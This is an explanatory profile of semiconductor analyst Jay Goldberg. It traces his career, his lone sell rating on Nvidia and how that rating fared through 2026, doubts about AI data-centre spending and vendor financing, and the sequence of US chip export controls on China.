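# Jay Goldberg on Nvidia, AI spending, China's chip industry and US export controls

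## Who Jay Goldberg is and where the analysis appears

Jay Goldberg is an American semiconductor analyst at Seaport Research Partners, a brokerage research firm. Outside the chip industry, Goldberg is known mostly as the only Wall Street analyst covering Nvidia, the leading supplier of artificial intelligence (AI) chips, who advises investors to sell the shares. Sternlicht (2025) reported this on 28 May 2025 in *The only analyst on Wall Street who has a ‘sell’ on Nvidia*. On 10 November 2026, MarketWatch's *Even Wall Street's lone Nvidia bear says forcing out CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reported that Nvidia still had one sell rating among 73 analysts.

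Goldberg also founded D2D Advisory, a consultancy for electronics companies. He writes the blog Digits to Dollars and co-hosts The Circuit, a podcast on the chip business. Since 2022 he has argued that US policy on chip exports to China lacks a clear aim. He came to both subjects through his career, first in China and then at two chip companies.

### Career and possible interests

The fullest biography of Goldberg is in The Wall Street Transcript, which publishes interviews with analysts and executives. It lists his jobs in order but without dates. He is from California, earned a degree in Chinese history at Berkeley and then lived in China for almost ten years (more than ten, according to the Embedded Vision Summit, an industry conference). After an MBA at the University of Chicago, he went into investment banking and then joined Deutsche Bank as a senior analyst of wireless and networking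 companies. According to his conference biography, he also took part in more than 20 initial public offerings, in which a company first sells shares to the public, and wrote a book about them. That background is particularly helpful for understanding how a company raises money when investors are keen and what happens to its plans when they are not.

Goldberg then moved from analysing companies to working for them. At Peregrine Semiconductor, a maker of radio chips, he ran investor relations and corporate development, which meant answering analysts' questions and looking for partners and acquisitions. At Qualcomm, best known for phone processors, he was a senior director of strategy and worked with the group trying to enter the data centre market. That job gave him a close view of how hard it is for a newcomer to sell chips to the large cloud companies.

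Goldberg shows little sign of lingering loyalty to Qualcomm, which competes with Nvidia in some markets, including processors for personal computers and AI chips for data centres. In an interview with Jiwei, a Chinese trade outlet, he said that Qualcomm had let its best processor designers go, that its top phone chips had fallen two years behind Apple's as a result, and that even Google found the company hard to work with.

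In the same interview, Jiwei introduced Goldberg as an American who knows China and who had helped Qualcomm negotiate a joint venture with a local government body. Jiwei did not name the venture, but it may be the company that Qualcomm and the government of Guizhou, an inland province in the south-west, announced in January 2016 to design and sell server chips in China, which fits the description well. Fortune (2016) reported that the province took 55% and a Qualcomm subsidiary 45%, with about $280 million in capital. Qualcomm (2016) promised to license its server chip technology to the venture and to supply research and development processes.

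The data-centre group's business was server chips, and the partner was a provincial government. Qualcomm's list of its other investments in China included a $150 million investment fund and work with the chipmaker SMIC, including a research venture in Shanghai, but no second venture with a local government. The match is therefore plausible but inferred, and only Jiwei's introduction supports the claim that Goldberg took part. Even if he did, this would not leave him with a current financial interest, because Li reported in *Qualcomm said to end chip partnership with local government* that the Guizhou company would wind down by the end of April 2019. If Goldberg did help to set it up, he saw at first hand how provincial money enters Chinese chipmaking and how such a venture can fail.

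D2D Advisory advises on strategy, fundraising and mergers, and a consultant who helps chip companies raise money has a reason to see room for them in the market. Yet in *10 Things We Hate About Nvidia*, a guest article from spring 2024, when he was running D2D, Goldberg judged that the start-up Groq posed no threat to Nvidia across large parts of the market, and he expected Nvidia's lead in data centres to last. He admired the company a year before he gave it the lone sell rating.

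By the end of April 2025, Goldberg was rating Nvidia for Seaport's clients, though ChinaTalk's *Trump's Semis Trade Policy* had still introduced him that month by the blog and the podcast. The job gives him an incentive to disagree with other analysts, whether or not his rating is right, because an analyst who agrees with everyone else gets little notice, and a lone rating on the most closely watched stock in the world is good publicity for a smaller brokerage.

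### The blog, the podcast and the client notes

Digits to Dollars is the best source for what Goldberg thought at a given date, because he writes and publishes the posts himself. TechSpot, a consumer technology site, runs his guest articles under the fuller name Jonathan Goldberg, and an editor there helps decide how they are presented. When readers complained that his article on Nvidia was far milder than its headline, a TechSpot editor replied in the comments that he had edited the article and vouched for it, including the headline.

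An interviewer can press Goldberg for reasons, which a blog post doesn't allow. Stratechery, the newsletter of the technology writer Ben Thompson, lists three interviews with Goldberg: one on Intel and chips in general; one on Nvidia, Arm and Intel; and one on the chip slowdown and the CHIPS Act, the US law that subsidises domestic chip factories. Panels are more useful on export controls. In ChinaTalk's *US-China Chip War with the Chip Avengers*, Goldberg discussed the Biden administration's new rules with three other analysts, including Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics. The ChinaTalk discussion of April 2025 covered loopholes in the newest restrictions.

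The Circuit describes itself as a podcast about the business and market of semiconductors. Goldberg's co-host is Ben Bajarin, chief executive of the research firm Creative Strategies. Episodes usually last 45 minutes to an hour and cover recent company results and deals. *Podcast appearances and mentions of Jay Goldberg*, a directory page on ivy.fm, lists episodes on a range of subjects. On 13 October 2025 the hosts discussed the partnership between OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and AMD, Nvidia's closest rival among chip companies, and the difficulty of financing data centres on the scale OpenAI wanted. On 3 November they discussed the many small cloud companies that now rent out Nvidia's chips, and what it means for Nvidia that its customers increasingly want to design their own.

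The recordings are better evidence than the written summaries, which tend to mix the two hosts' opinions even though the hosts disagree about Nvidia. One summary also misdates the 2026 CES electronics show to 2023. On 20 November 2025, the news site The Information had the hosts debate Nvidia's future, billing it as bull against bear.

Goldberg's formal ratings, forecasts and price targets appear in Seaport's client notes, which the public sees less of than his other work. Brokerages write such notes for paying investors, and other readers see only what reporters quote or paraphrase. In November 2026, for instance, Goldberg wrote to clients about the Nvidia board's investigation of Jensen Huang, then the chief executive. MarketWatch quoted a few phrases, including his view that Huang's departure "would be a mistake for everyone involved", and paraphrased the rest. Huang resigned two days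 later, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Jensen Huang Resigns from NVIDIA After 33 Years as CEO* (2026). The MarketWatch story included Goldberg's opinion of Huang but not the forecasts behind his sell rating or the note's disclosures. US industry rules require analysts to state in their reports any financial interest in the companies they cover, but news stories seldom repeat these statements.

### How ratings and price targets work

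Analysts at brokerages are called "sell-side" because their firms sell research and trading services to investment funds, the "buy side". They forecast a company's profits and use the forecast to set a price target, the share price they expect, usually within about a year. They often calculate it by multiplying the forecast profit per share by the multiple they think investors ought to pay.

Figures from Thoelcke (2026), in *Only One Analyst Rates Nvidia a Sell*, show how much a price target depends on the earnings multiple. Analysts on average expected Nvidia to earn $15.91 a share in its 2028 fiscal year, and the closing price of $186.64 on 6 November 2026 was about 12 times that. An analyst who accepted the forecast and thought 20 was a fair multiple would set a target of about $318. With a multiple of 10, the same forecast would give a target of about $159, which is below the closing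 price and would support a sell.

The rating condenses the analyst's view into a recommendation to buy, hold or sell. Some firms judge a stock by its expected return and others by how it should do against similar companies. A sell rating of the second kind can be right even if the stock doubles, provided its peers triple. Goldberg's first rating on Nvidia had both elements. Ashraf reported in *Nvidia Gets A Rare ‘Sell’ Rating On Wall Street* that the target was $100, about 8% below the previous close of $109.20, and that Goldberg argued the shares might do worse than those of Nvidia's peers.

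Sell ratings on large technology companies are rare. By Thoelcke's count, 59 of 62 analysts rated Nvidia a buy in November 2026, two a hold and one a sell. (The total is lower than MarketWatch's 73, probably because data services track different sets of firms.) Sherwood News' *There's only one Wall Street analyst with a sell rating on Nvidia* attributes the scarcity of sell ratings to herding, in which analysts at the big banks and research houses tend to reach the same conclusion about the same large companies.

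Incentives offer a fuller explanation. Many brokerages belong to banks that hope to sell services to the companies their analysts rate, and the analysts want access to those companies' managers. A buy recommendation may interest any client with money to invest, while a sell is useful only to clients who own the stock or are willing to bet against it. Analysts also put their careers at less risk if they make the same mistake as their peers than if they are wrong alone.

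For these reasons, the average rating is a weak guide to what analysts expect, and the average price target changes slowly. On 9 November 2026 the average target was $327.14, 84% above the share price, after the shares had fallen 22% in a month. Such a gap can mean that the stock is undervalued or that analysts have not yet lowered their targets. In these conditions, even a downgrade from buy to hold is a serious criticism. Aletheia Capital made that downgrade in the same week and withdrew its $340 target. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bernstein's Stacy Rasgon Downgrades Nvidia After Jensen Huang's Exit* (2026) reported that Rasgon, of the brokerage Bernstein, gave up a long-standing buy rating after Huang left.

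### Who designs, makes and buys AI chips

Most companies that design AI chips do not manufacture them. Nvidia and AMD design graphics processing units (GPUs), which began as chips for video games and now train and run AI models. Google designs a custom AI chip, the TPU, for its own use, and Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have since done the same, often with help from specialists such as Broadcom. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips for others), manufactures nearly all of these designs. Collins (2023), in *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company*, put TSMC's share of the world's non-memory chips in 2022 at 30% and described its hold on the most advanced ones as an effective monopoly. The industry calls the newest manufacturing processes the leading edge and the older ones, which still make most chips, the trailing edge. TSMC depends on foreign suppliers, above all the Dutch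 company ASML, which makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China's largest foundry, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced of those machines.

The biggest buyers are the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They use some of the chips themselves and rent out the rest. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. Goldberg counted roughly a dozen independent neoclouds in 2024 and noted that Nvidia had invested in many of them. AI developers such as OpenAI rent from both groups and also make deals directly with chipmakers. Several of the largest buyers also design chips, but some could drop Nvidia more easily than others. Google controls the software that runs on its TPUs, so it can design the chips and software to work together. Amazon has to run whatever its cloud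 customers bring, and Goldberg said those customers strongly preferred Nvidia in 2024.

### US chip controls in outline

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls that figure in Goldberg's commentary. The main steps came in this order:

- May 2019: BIS added the Chinese technology company Huawei to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which American firms may not export controlled goods without a licence. SMIC followed in December 2020. Goldberg, who followed the list closely, told Jiwei that he could not work out how officials chose the names.
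- 7 October 2022: BIS moved from single companies to the country as a whole. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, from a Washington research institute, describes the aim as cutting China off from high-end chips and from the equipment and know-how to make them.
- 17 October 2023: BIS tightened these rules substantially. It expanded them again in December 2024, as ICLE, a law and economics research centre, recounts.
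- April 2025: The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Formally this was a new licence requirement.
- July 2025: The administration reversed the decision. In August it agreed to license such sales in return for a share of the revenue from Nvidia and AMD, a plan that Stratechery called dubious even while approving of the general direction of policy.
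- December 2025: President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds.
- 19 November 2026: A BIS rule took effect that requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Until then Chinese developers had been able to rent abroad the Nvidia chips that they could not import.

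## Nvidia's lead in AI chips and the case against its shares

In the quarter to July 2026 Nvidia's data-centre sales were 117% higher than a year earlier. Yet Thoelcke reported that in early November its shares were slightly cheaper than a year earlier. A share price already includes the profits that investors expect. If they expect sales to double, a doubling gives them no reason to pay more, so a company can lead its market while its shares do badly. Goldberg admired Nvidia's business but rated its shares a sell.

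### "10 Things We Hate About Nvidia"

In the spring 2024 TechSpot article of this name, Goldberg tested his confidence in Nvidia's lead by looking for ways he might be wrong.

Nvidia dominated training, the stage at which an AI model learns from data. Goldberg expected a larger market in inference, the running of finished models for users, where buyers would care more about cost than top speed, leaving room for more competitors. The existing ones did not impress him. He thought AMD's MI300 could win a niche and Intel's chip was too limited. The most serious competition came from the hyperscalers' own designs. Google had trained its Gemini model on TPUs, which Goldberg called the only major crack in Nvidia's dominance of training. Microsoft and Meta had only just produced their first attempts, and he thought both would rely heavily on Nvidia and AMD for a few more years.

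Nvidia's software protected it from most of these rivals. Developers program its chips through a layer called CUDA. Goldberg saw the name as shorthand for a host of features that let programmers control the chips at a very low level, and he thought it too simple to treat CUDA as the whole explanation for the company's lead, as many people do. He could see no weakness in that advantage. When people promoted an alternative standard to him, he asked how many chips currently supported it, and he had yet to get a good answer. He thought only the hyperscalers were probably capable of leaving CUDA, and all of them were looking for a way to do it.

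The other protection was networking. A large AI model runs across many servers, and the links between them limit its speed. Nvidia owned the best links, InfiniBand, which it acquired with the network company Mellanox. Goldberg saw a risk here as well, because in many uses the advantage of Nvidia's complete systems came largely from the network. The rest of the industry was working hard on Ultra Ethernet, a faster version of the ordinary standard. If it worked, customers would have less reason to buy everything from Nvidia.

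Selling complete systems also exposes Nvidia to what the industry calls the bullwhip. When final demand slips a little, each buyer in the supply chain cuts orders by more than its own sales fell, because it also has stock to use up, and the supplier at the far end suffers the largest drop. Nvidia had been through this before. Goldberg did not forecast another such drop, but he thought one would do far more damage now that Nvidia's systems were much bigger and more expensive.

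Goldberg's last worry was that AI progress might stall, or that a developer might find a kind of model that needed far fewer GPUs. He considered both unlikely, though he advised anyone building a case against Nvidia to start with a stall in progress. He concluded that the biggest threat to the company was its own success, which was forcing customers to respond. By then they were complaining about its prices, long lead times and allocation of scarce parts.

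### The sell case of April 2025

Goldberg began covering Nvidia for Seaport on 30 April 2025. He based his $100 target on four main arguments, as well as a forecast of slower AI spending in 2026. Only the argument about the hyperscalers' chips had featured prominently in the TechSpot article.

**The good news is already in the price.** Goldberg called Nvidia a leading beneficiary of the AI boom whose prospects were "well understood and largely priced into the stock", according to Ashraf. This claim explains why a good company could be a poor investment, while his other arguments only identify risks. It is hard to test directly because nobody can observe what investors expect ten quarters ahead, but later events are strong evidence against it, at least for April 2025. Analysts then expected revenue of about $43 billion for the current quarter. Five quarters later, revenue was $96.22 billion,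 and by October 2026 the shares had more than doubled. They should not have risen so much if the April 2025 price already reflected that growth.

The bulls expected more growth than the market assumed. In the summer of 2025 Loop Capital had the highest target on Wall Street, $250, which Sherwood News contrasted with Goldberg's. Nvidia's record close, $239.24 on 6 October 2026, was much closer to Loop's target. Goldberg had named unforeseen advances in AI and a new surge in demand as a risk to his rating.

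**Supply limits leave little room to beat forecasts.** Shares in a closely watched company tend to rise when its results are better than analysts predicted. According to Insider Monkey's *NVDA Receives a Rare Sell Rating From Analyst*, Goldberg told Yahoo Finance that this would be difficult for Nvidia because it had already sold all the chips it could produce that year from Blackwell, its newest generation. He also told Sternlicht that TSMC had reached the limit of its capacity to make them.

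This was wrong as a forecast of results. Morgan Stanley noted that revenue had exceeded the company's guidance by $3 billion for two quarters running, according to *Sell-side on Nvidia (NVDA)*, a round-up by the market news service Newsquawk. The results published in August 2026 were about $4 billion above analysts' estimates. Capacity was limited at any given time, but suppliers expanded it, and Nvidia placed ever larger orders to make sure they did.

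Goldberg was more accurate about the effect on the shares. Kawa reported in *What Wall Street's saying about Nvidia's Q1 results* that they fell after the spring 2026 results, for the fourth time in a row, even though Nvidia had again beaten forecasts. Investors had apparently come to expect this, so a beat of the usual size disappointed them. Vivek Arya of Bank of America dismissed the reaction as noise and raised his price target to $350.

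**The systems are hard to deploy.** Goldberg's research had found "cooling, configuration and orchestration challenges" that ordinary data centres do not face. A customer who can't get the last delivery running has less reason to order the next. But a late installation usually postpones a sale rather than cancelling it, so the effect on several years' profits may be small. The difficulty may also favour Nvidia, since a buyer who struggles with one supplier's matched chips, software and network would probably struggle more with parts from three. In December 2025 Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley wrote that customers' greatest worry for the coming year was whether they could get enough Nvidia products. Installation problems therefore do not seem to be holding the market back, and this argument has the least evidence of the four.

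**The largest customers are designing their own chips.** Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were all working on alternatives, and a company that spends billions of dollars on chips can afford to. Goldberg therefore made Broadcom, which helps companies design such chips, his top pick among chip companies. He told Sternlicht that the AI chip market was largely a contest between Nvidia and Broadcom, and thought investors had not fully understood Broadcom's role in it.

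Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered this objection in December 2025. He told CNBC that Nvidia had long competed with chips built for a single kind of work and still had the advantage because of CUDA and the range of things its GPUs could do. Goldberg's own article supports part of that reply, because if only a handful of companies can do without CUDA, everyone else remains Nvidia's customer. But those few companies are the biggest buyers, so if they left, Nvidia would lose a larger share of its revenue than of its customers.

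So far the market has grown fast enough for both Nvidia and its rivals. One bullish analyst, quoted by the Miami Herald in May 2026, thought Nvidia still took most of the hyperscalers' spending on AI equipment and cited an order pipeline of more than $1 trillion for its two newest generations. Six months later Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein thought the rivals were gaining real market share. According to 24/7 Wall St., Broadcom had forecast data-centre revenue of $115 billion in 2027 and $230 billion in 2028, and AMD's GPU sales were heading for about $40 billion. Nvidia's total revenue in the quarter to July 2026 was $96 billion. Its rivals are still much smaller, but Broadcom's forecast for 2028 is about 60% of Nvidia's annual revenue at that rate.

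Nvidia also expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the product, to fall from 75% to 71–72% by the end of its financial year. Competition and more expensive components might each explain some of the fall, but the margin alone is not enough to tell their effects apart.

### From $100 to $140

Goldberg repeated his sell rating and $100 target on 28 May 2025, when the shares were at around $136. When Sherwood News wrote about him that summer, the shares would have had to fall 37% to reach his target. By 20 November he had raised it to $140, according to Asianet Newsable's report on his debate on The Information's podcast. He conceded with this 40% increase that the old target was too low, but he kept the sell rating.

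Goldberg's argument also changed. At first he treated competition as a medium-term concern, behind valuation and supply. On the podcast he said that AMD was catching up. Ten days later he put competition first in a note to clients, writing, "We see Nvidia facing growing competitive pressure" (excerpted in Tiger Newspress' *Top Calls on Wall Street*, 2025). He argued that Nvidia was using various sales mechanisms to cope and that its accounts did not fully reflect them. This criticism is part of the wider question of how AI spending is financed.

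Google's TPU had become the centre of the competitive case against Nvidia. According to Asianet Newsable's account of the note, Goldberg thought that TPUs already outperformed Nvidia's systems in some workloads, and he was surprised by how actively Google was promoting them to outside developers. In 2024 he had treated Google as a special case because it designed its chip around software that it controlled. The promotion matters more than the performance because, if other companies' programmers learn to use TPUs, Nvidia faces competition for the customers CUDA was supposed to keep, as well as the loss of Google's own orders.

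When MarketWatch confirmed the sell rating on 10 November 2026, it gave no target, so it is unclear whether $140 still stood.

### The note on Jensen Huang

Goldberg defended Huang that day. Nvidia's board was investigating whether Huang, its chief executive, had been the target of a foreign intelligence operation. Goldberg told clients that "there is an organized political campaign against" him, citing the timing of the allegations and a year of reports that people in Washington resented Huang's closeness to President Trump. Goldberg was not sure how accurate those reports were, but he expected more bad news if they were true.

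Goldberg did not agree with everything Huang had done, but he opposed forcing him out because he expected that to be a major problem for Nvidia. He knew of nobody who could readily take over, since a successor would inherit a company structured around Huang. Goldberg said Huang has dozens of direct reports and few layers of management beneath him, which makes Nvidia quick to act but also involves him in every major decision.

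The board reinstated Huang with immediate effect on 23 November, eleven days after he resigned, Revell (2026) reported for Fox Business in *What Jensen Huang’s return means for Nvidia*. Investors evidently agreed with Goldberg about Huang's importance. The shares had fallen 22.9% in the week before his return and rose 31.5% on the day, according to the German market report *Nvidia feiert Huangs Rückkehr, der S&P 500 holt nur die Hälfte auf* (2026).

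Other analysts had meanwhile turned more cautious for reasons different from Goldberg's. HSBC, for example, downgraded the shares after the resignation and cut its target to $170 (Ehsan, 2026, *HSBC Just Downgraded Nvidia and Cut Its Target to $170*). The 2025 sell case did not concern Huang's position, so the losses that followed from the affair do not confirm Goldberg's forecast.

### How the rating has done

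Nvidia's recovery did not last. The shares lost about 8% the day after the jump, AFP's *Huang’s Return Fails to Ease Doubts as Nvidia Shares Slide* (2026) reported, and Haines (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Nvidia Stock Rating*, put them at about $152 a few days later. That price is consistent with the other reports, since Dow Jones' *Nvidia on Track for Lowest Close Since July 2025* (2026) implies a close of $162.85 on 13 November, and the three percentage moves that followed bring it to $152.

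That price was out of date by the end of the next week. The shares fell another 7.8% on Friday 4 December, after news that Nvidia would file its quarterly report late and that OpenAI's revenue had stalled, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks*. The next day, *It Would Be Precisely the Wrong Person Today* (Phillips, 2026) gave an example in which 2,000 shares made up about 12% of savings of $2.4 million, or roughly $144 a share. Those figures are rounded, so the actual close may have been a few dollars higher or lower.

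| Starting point | Nvidia share price | Change to about $144 on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Close before the first sell rating, 29 April 2025 | $109.20 | +32% |
| Rating repeated with the $100 target, 28 May 2025 | about $136 | +6% |
| Last close before the note with the $140 target, 28 November 2025 | $177 | −19% |
| Record close, 6 October 2026 | $239.24 | −40% |

Someone who sold when Goldberg first rated the shares missed a gain of about a third, and at the October high the missed gain was 119%. The $100 target was also wrong, as the shares were still above $160 in April 2026, a year after Goldberg set it.

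The $140 target did much better. Nvidia's shares closed at roughly $126 on 20 November 2026, exactly a year after the podcast on which Goldberg had defended it. But the timing was due in large part to the Huang affair. At the end of October, before most of the damage, the shares were at about $205, 16% above their price when Goldberg repeated the call. Without the resignation, they might well not have fallen to the target before it expired. Investors had also become less willing to pay for Nvidia's growth, as Goldberg had argued they should be. In the three months to early November, analysts raised their average profit forecast for the 2028 financial year from $12.81 to $15.91 a share, but the price still fell.

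The bulls have not done well lately either. Bank of America's $350 target from the spring is more than twice the December price, although the forecast runs until about May 2027.

All these figures measure whether Nvidia's shares rose or fell, but Goldberg's first note predicted that they would do worse than those of its peers. His record on that prediction is much better. AMD's shares cost a little under $100 at the end of April 2025. On 9 November 2026 they traded at $502.14, up almost 12% on a day when Nvidia's fell 5% to $177.20, according to the quotes published with StockStory's *Why Nvidia (NVDA) shares are trading lower today* (2026). AMD had therefore risen more than fivefold since the first rating, and Nvidia by 62%. AMD also fell sharply in the December sell-off, losing over 8% on the 4th while Broadcom lost 4% or more, according to the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻's *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售！*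 (2026). But AMD would have had to lose about three-quarters of its November price to do as badly as Nvidia over the whole period.

Broadcom is the fairer comparison, because Goldberg chose it in advance. Its shares more than doubled, from a little over $190 at the end of April 2025 to about $400 at the end of November, while Nvidia's rose 62%. A client who sold Nvidia and bought Broadcom on his advice was well ahead after those seven months, though one who only bet against Nvidia had lost a lot of money. AMD's rise is weaker evidence of foresight, because in 2024 Goldberg had expected the company to win no more than a niche, and he did not say it was catching up until its shares had doubled.

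## Whether AI data-centre spending can last

Nvidia's sales depend on a small group of companies continuing to build data centres. Whether they can continue depends on whether people use AI, whether that use earns enough to pay for the data centres, and how many of the orders exist only because chipmakers helped to finance them. People arguing about an AI bubble often treat these as one question, but the answers can differ. For example, a company can have millions of users and lose money on each of them, and a chipmaker's sales can double because it has guaranteed its customers' debts.

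Goldberg's early doubts concerned the returns on AI. By late 2025 he was more worried about how customers were paying for their chips.

### The forecast of a slowdown in 2026

In his first note on Nvidia, in April 2025, Goldberg wrote of "mounting questions" about how useful AI was in practice. Companies had spent heavily on it and were still looking for profitable uses, so he expected their AI spending to slow in 2026. He did not yet think there was necessarily a bubble, according to TipRanks' *'Time to Wave Bye-Bye,' Says Analyst About Nvidia Stock* (2025), but he thought it could take "many years before true utility becomes apparent". A month later he told Sternlicht that Nvidia's growth was levelling off.

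By October Goldberg was calling AI spending a bubble. "At some point, the spending will stop," he told Bloomberg (quoted by Hamid in *Jay Goldberg stands alone with the only Nvidia sell rating*). He argued that the spending depended on six companies: Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and OpenAI. Analysts expected the five listed companies to invest nearly $400 billion in 2025, over two-thirds more than the year before, and OpenAI planned to spend more than $1 trillion in all. Goldberg doubted the timetable more than the technology. He agreed on Bloomberg Television that AI could become immensely powerful, but added, "No technology this big has ever been adopted in a straight line" (quoted by Wilkins in *Wall Street Analyst Warns That Nvidia Is Facing Serious Trouble*).

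Investors who disagreed pointed to heavy use of the chips. Moon Surana, a portfolio manager at Harding Loevner, saw no overcapacity or idle GPUs, according to Wallstreetcn's *Set a target price of $100! NVIDIA's "only short* (2025). That is good evidence that people use AI, but a fully used GPU can be serving free users or a start-up that is spending its investors' money.

Nvidia's revenue growth sped up in 2026, the year in which Goldberg expected budgets to slow. Revenue for the quarter to 25 October 2026 was $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, compared with growth of 62% in the October quarter of 2025. Data-centre revenue rose 110% to $107.6 billion, after growing at a similar pace in the July quarter. Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the quarter to January, which has an extra week. It also raised its growth forecast for the following financial year from 70% to about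 75%, as Kerravala (2026) reported in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*.

Goldberg's forecast for 2026 was wrong. AMD and Broadcom, like Nvidia, were selling more AI chips, so the whole market was growing and Nvidia was not just taking business from rivals. His broader prediction that spending will stop "at some point" has no date, so no results can refute it, and it is little help to an investor deciding when to sell.

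### The comparison with Cisco

Goldberg told Bloomberg in October 2025 that the AI boom followed the pattern of the late 1990s telecoms boom, when telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for the internet traffic they expected. Cisco, which sold the equipment that directs this traffic, briefly became the world's most valuable company in March 2000. But capacity grew even faster than traffic, and many of the telecoms companies ran out of money, cancelled their orders and went bankrupt. Cisco had ordered parts for sales that never happened, and in 2001 it wrote off more than $2 billion of them. The internet became as important as the optimists had expected, yet Cisco's shares had still not regained their 2000 peak when Goldberg made the comparison. A month later Michael Burry, who bet against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, also compared Nvidia to Cisco, as Rogelberg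 (2025) reported in *'Big Short' investor Michael Burry warns Nvidia is the Cisco equivalent*.

The comparison holds best for the seller's position in the supply chain. Like Cisco, Nvidia sells equipment to companies that are building ahead of their revenue, so its orders can fall even while more people use AI. It also has to order parts long in advance. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia spent about $29 billion making what it sold that quarter, so at the same rate the commitments would cover more than three years of production. They will cover less time if sales grow as Nvidia expects. If customers cancelled their orders, Nvidia could face a write-off far larger than Cisco's.

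The comparison with Cisco is weaker on share price. At the peak, Cisco's shares cost more than 100 times its expected yearly profit, whereas in early November 2026 Nvidia's cost about 12 times its expected yearly profit. Cisco's shareholders could therefore lose most of their money even if the business recovered, while Nvidia's would probably lose that much only if its profits collapsed.

Chips also age much faster than cable. Fibre that nobody needed in 2001 could still carry traffic ten years later, but a GPU that stands idle for five years is worth very little. This is bad for the buyers, who can't wait for demand to catch up, but it protects Nvidia from a glut that lasts a decade. Goldberg thought that buyers were already taking longer to earn back the price of a chip: 18 months to two years, against six months in 2022. (The figures come from AllMind AI's *Only one analyst has a sell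 rating on Nvidia*, a machine-written summary, so they need some caution.)

The most important difference is that many telecoms companies depended on debt, while Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta make large profits from other businesses. A disappointing year for AI would not bankrupt them. But these hyperscalers account for a shrinking share of Nvidia's growth. In the October 2026 quarter, Nvidia's data-centre sales to other customers almost tripled to $47.5 billion, so those customers provided more than half of the increase over the year. They include the neoclouds, many of which borrow to buy their GPUs. The hyperscalers' own orders also depend partly on start-ups, because OpenAI rents much of its computing power from Microsoft and Oracle.

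### How chipmakers finance their customers

In November 2025 Goldberg gave Nvidia full credit for a good quarter but questioned how long its customers, especially the neoclouds, could keep spending (Axios, *Nvidia results impress even the Wall Street bear*, 2025). The next day he said it was getting harder "to generate demand, to pay for demand, to finance demand" (Shanthi M, *Is Nvidia's Lone Bear Vindicated?*, 2025). He had already told Bloomberg that an obscure company's failure could easily spread through the supply chain.

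In vendor financing, a seller helps customers buy its products. The seller may invest in a customer, guarantee that customer's loans or promise to rent back whatever the customer can't use. A hypothetical example shows how this affects a chipmaker's accounts.

Suppose a neocloud wants $1 billion of GPUs that cost the chipmaker $250 million to make. The neocloud has $100 million of its own. The chipmaker buys $100 million of new shares in it, and a bank lends the remaining $800 million because the chipmaker guarantees up to $300 million of any loss. On delivery the chipmaker books $1 billion of revenue, just as it would if the buyer had used only its own money. It records the shares as an asset but discloses most of the guarantee only in the notes to its accounts.

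The neocloud rents the GPUs to an AI start-up and repays the bank from the rent. After a year the start-up runs out of money and stops paying. The neocloud, which still owes $600 million, fails. The bank seizes the GPUs but can sell them for only $350 million, because newer chips are available and other neoclouds are selling too. The chipmaker has to pay the remaining $250 million, and its shares in the neocloud are worthless.

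| Item | Chipmaker's result, $ million |
|---|---|
| Revenue booked on delivery | 1,000 |
| Cost of making the GPUs | −250 |
| Loss on the neocloud's shares | −100 |
| Payment to the bank under the guarantee | −250 |
| Remaining profit | 400 |

The chipmaker still makes money on the deal because its margin is so high. With a margin of 30% instead of 75%, it would have lost $50 million. The greater damage comes later, when the chipmaker misses out on the $1 billion order it expected from the neocloud the next year, worth $750 million in gross profit, and the bank's cheap second-hand GPUs compete with new ones. Anyone who used the first year's revenue to judge what customers could afford was also misled.

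Goldberg's note of 30 November 2025 criticised Nvidia's "opaque accounting". Nvidia had committed $26 billion to renting cloud computing, which it said would support research and its own cloud services. According to Asianet Newsable, Goldberg thought the commitments worked more like a rebate, with Nvidia promising to take capacity that its customers could not fill. A company generally has to deduct payments to customers from its revenue unless it receives something distinct in return, at a fair price. The rent is therefore an ordinary expense if Nvidia needs the computing power, but if it doesn't, Nvidia has in effect sold its chips at a discount and overstated its sales.

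Outsiders cannot easily tell which is the case, and Goldberg did not claim to have found wrongdoing. The $26 billion was less than half of Nvidia's revenue in the October 2025 quarter, so even if all of it were a rebate, most of the reported sales would remain. Goldberg's point about the trend was better supported. Nvidia had invested $6 billion in private companies that year and promised $17 billion more, and an unsigned agreement with OpenAI could add $100 billion.

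In 2026 he applied the same test to Broadcom and cut his rating on its shares from buy to neutral. Broadcom's revenue was on course to grow 60% that year, helped by orders for Google's and Anthropic's custom chips. But Goldberg argued that AMD, Nvidia and Broadcom all now had to help data-centre builders raise money, according to Webull's *This Broadcom Analyst Is No Longer Bullish Despite Google Agreement*. He considered Nvidia's problems greater than Broadcom's and doubted that all the announced data centres could open on schedule.

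The downgrade makes his argument about financing more credible because he applied it to Broadcom, which he had favoured, as well as to Nvidia, which he had advised clients to sell. It also shows a limit to his earlier advice to prefer Broadcom. An investor who fears that Nvidia will lose customers to custom chips can buy Broadcom instead, but both companies will lose sales if those customers run out of money.

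### Nvidia's guarantees

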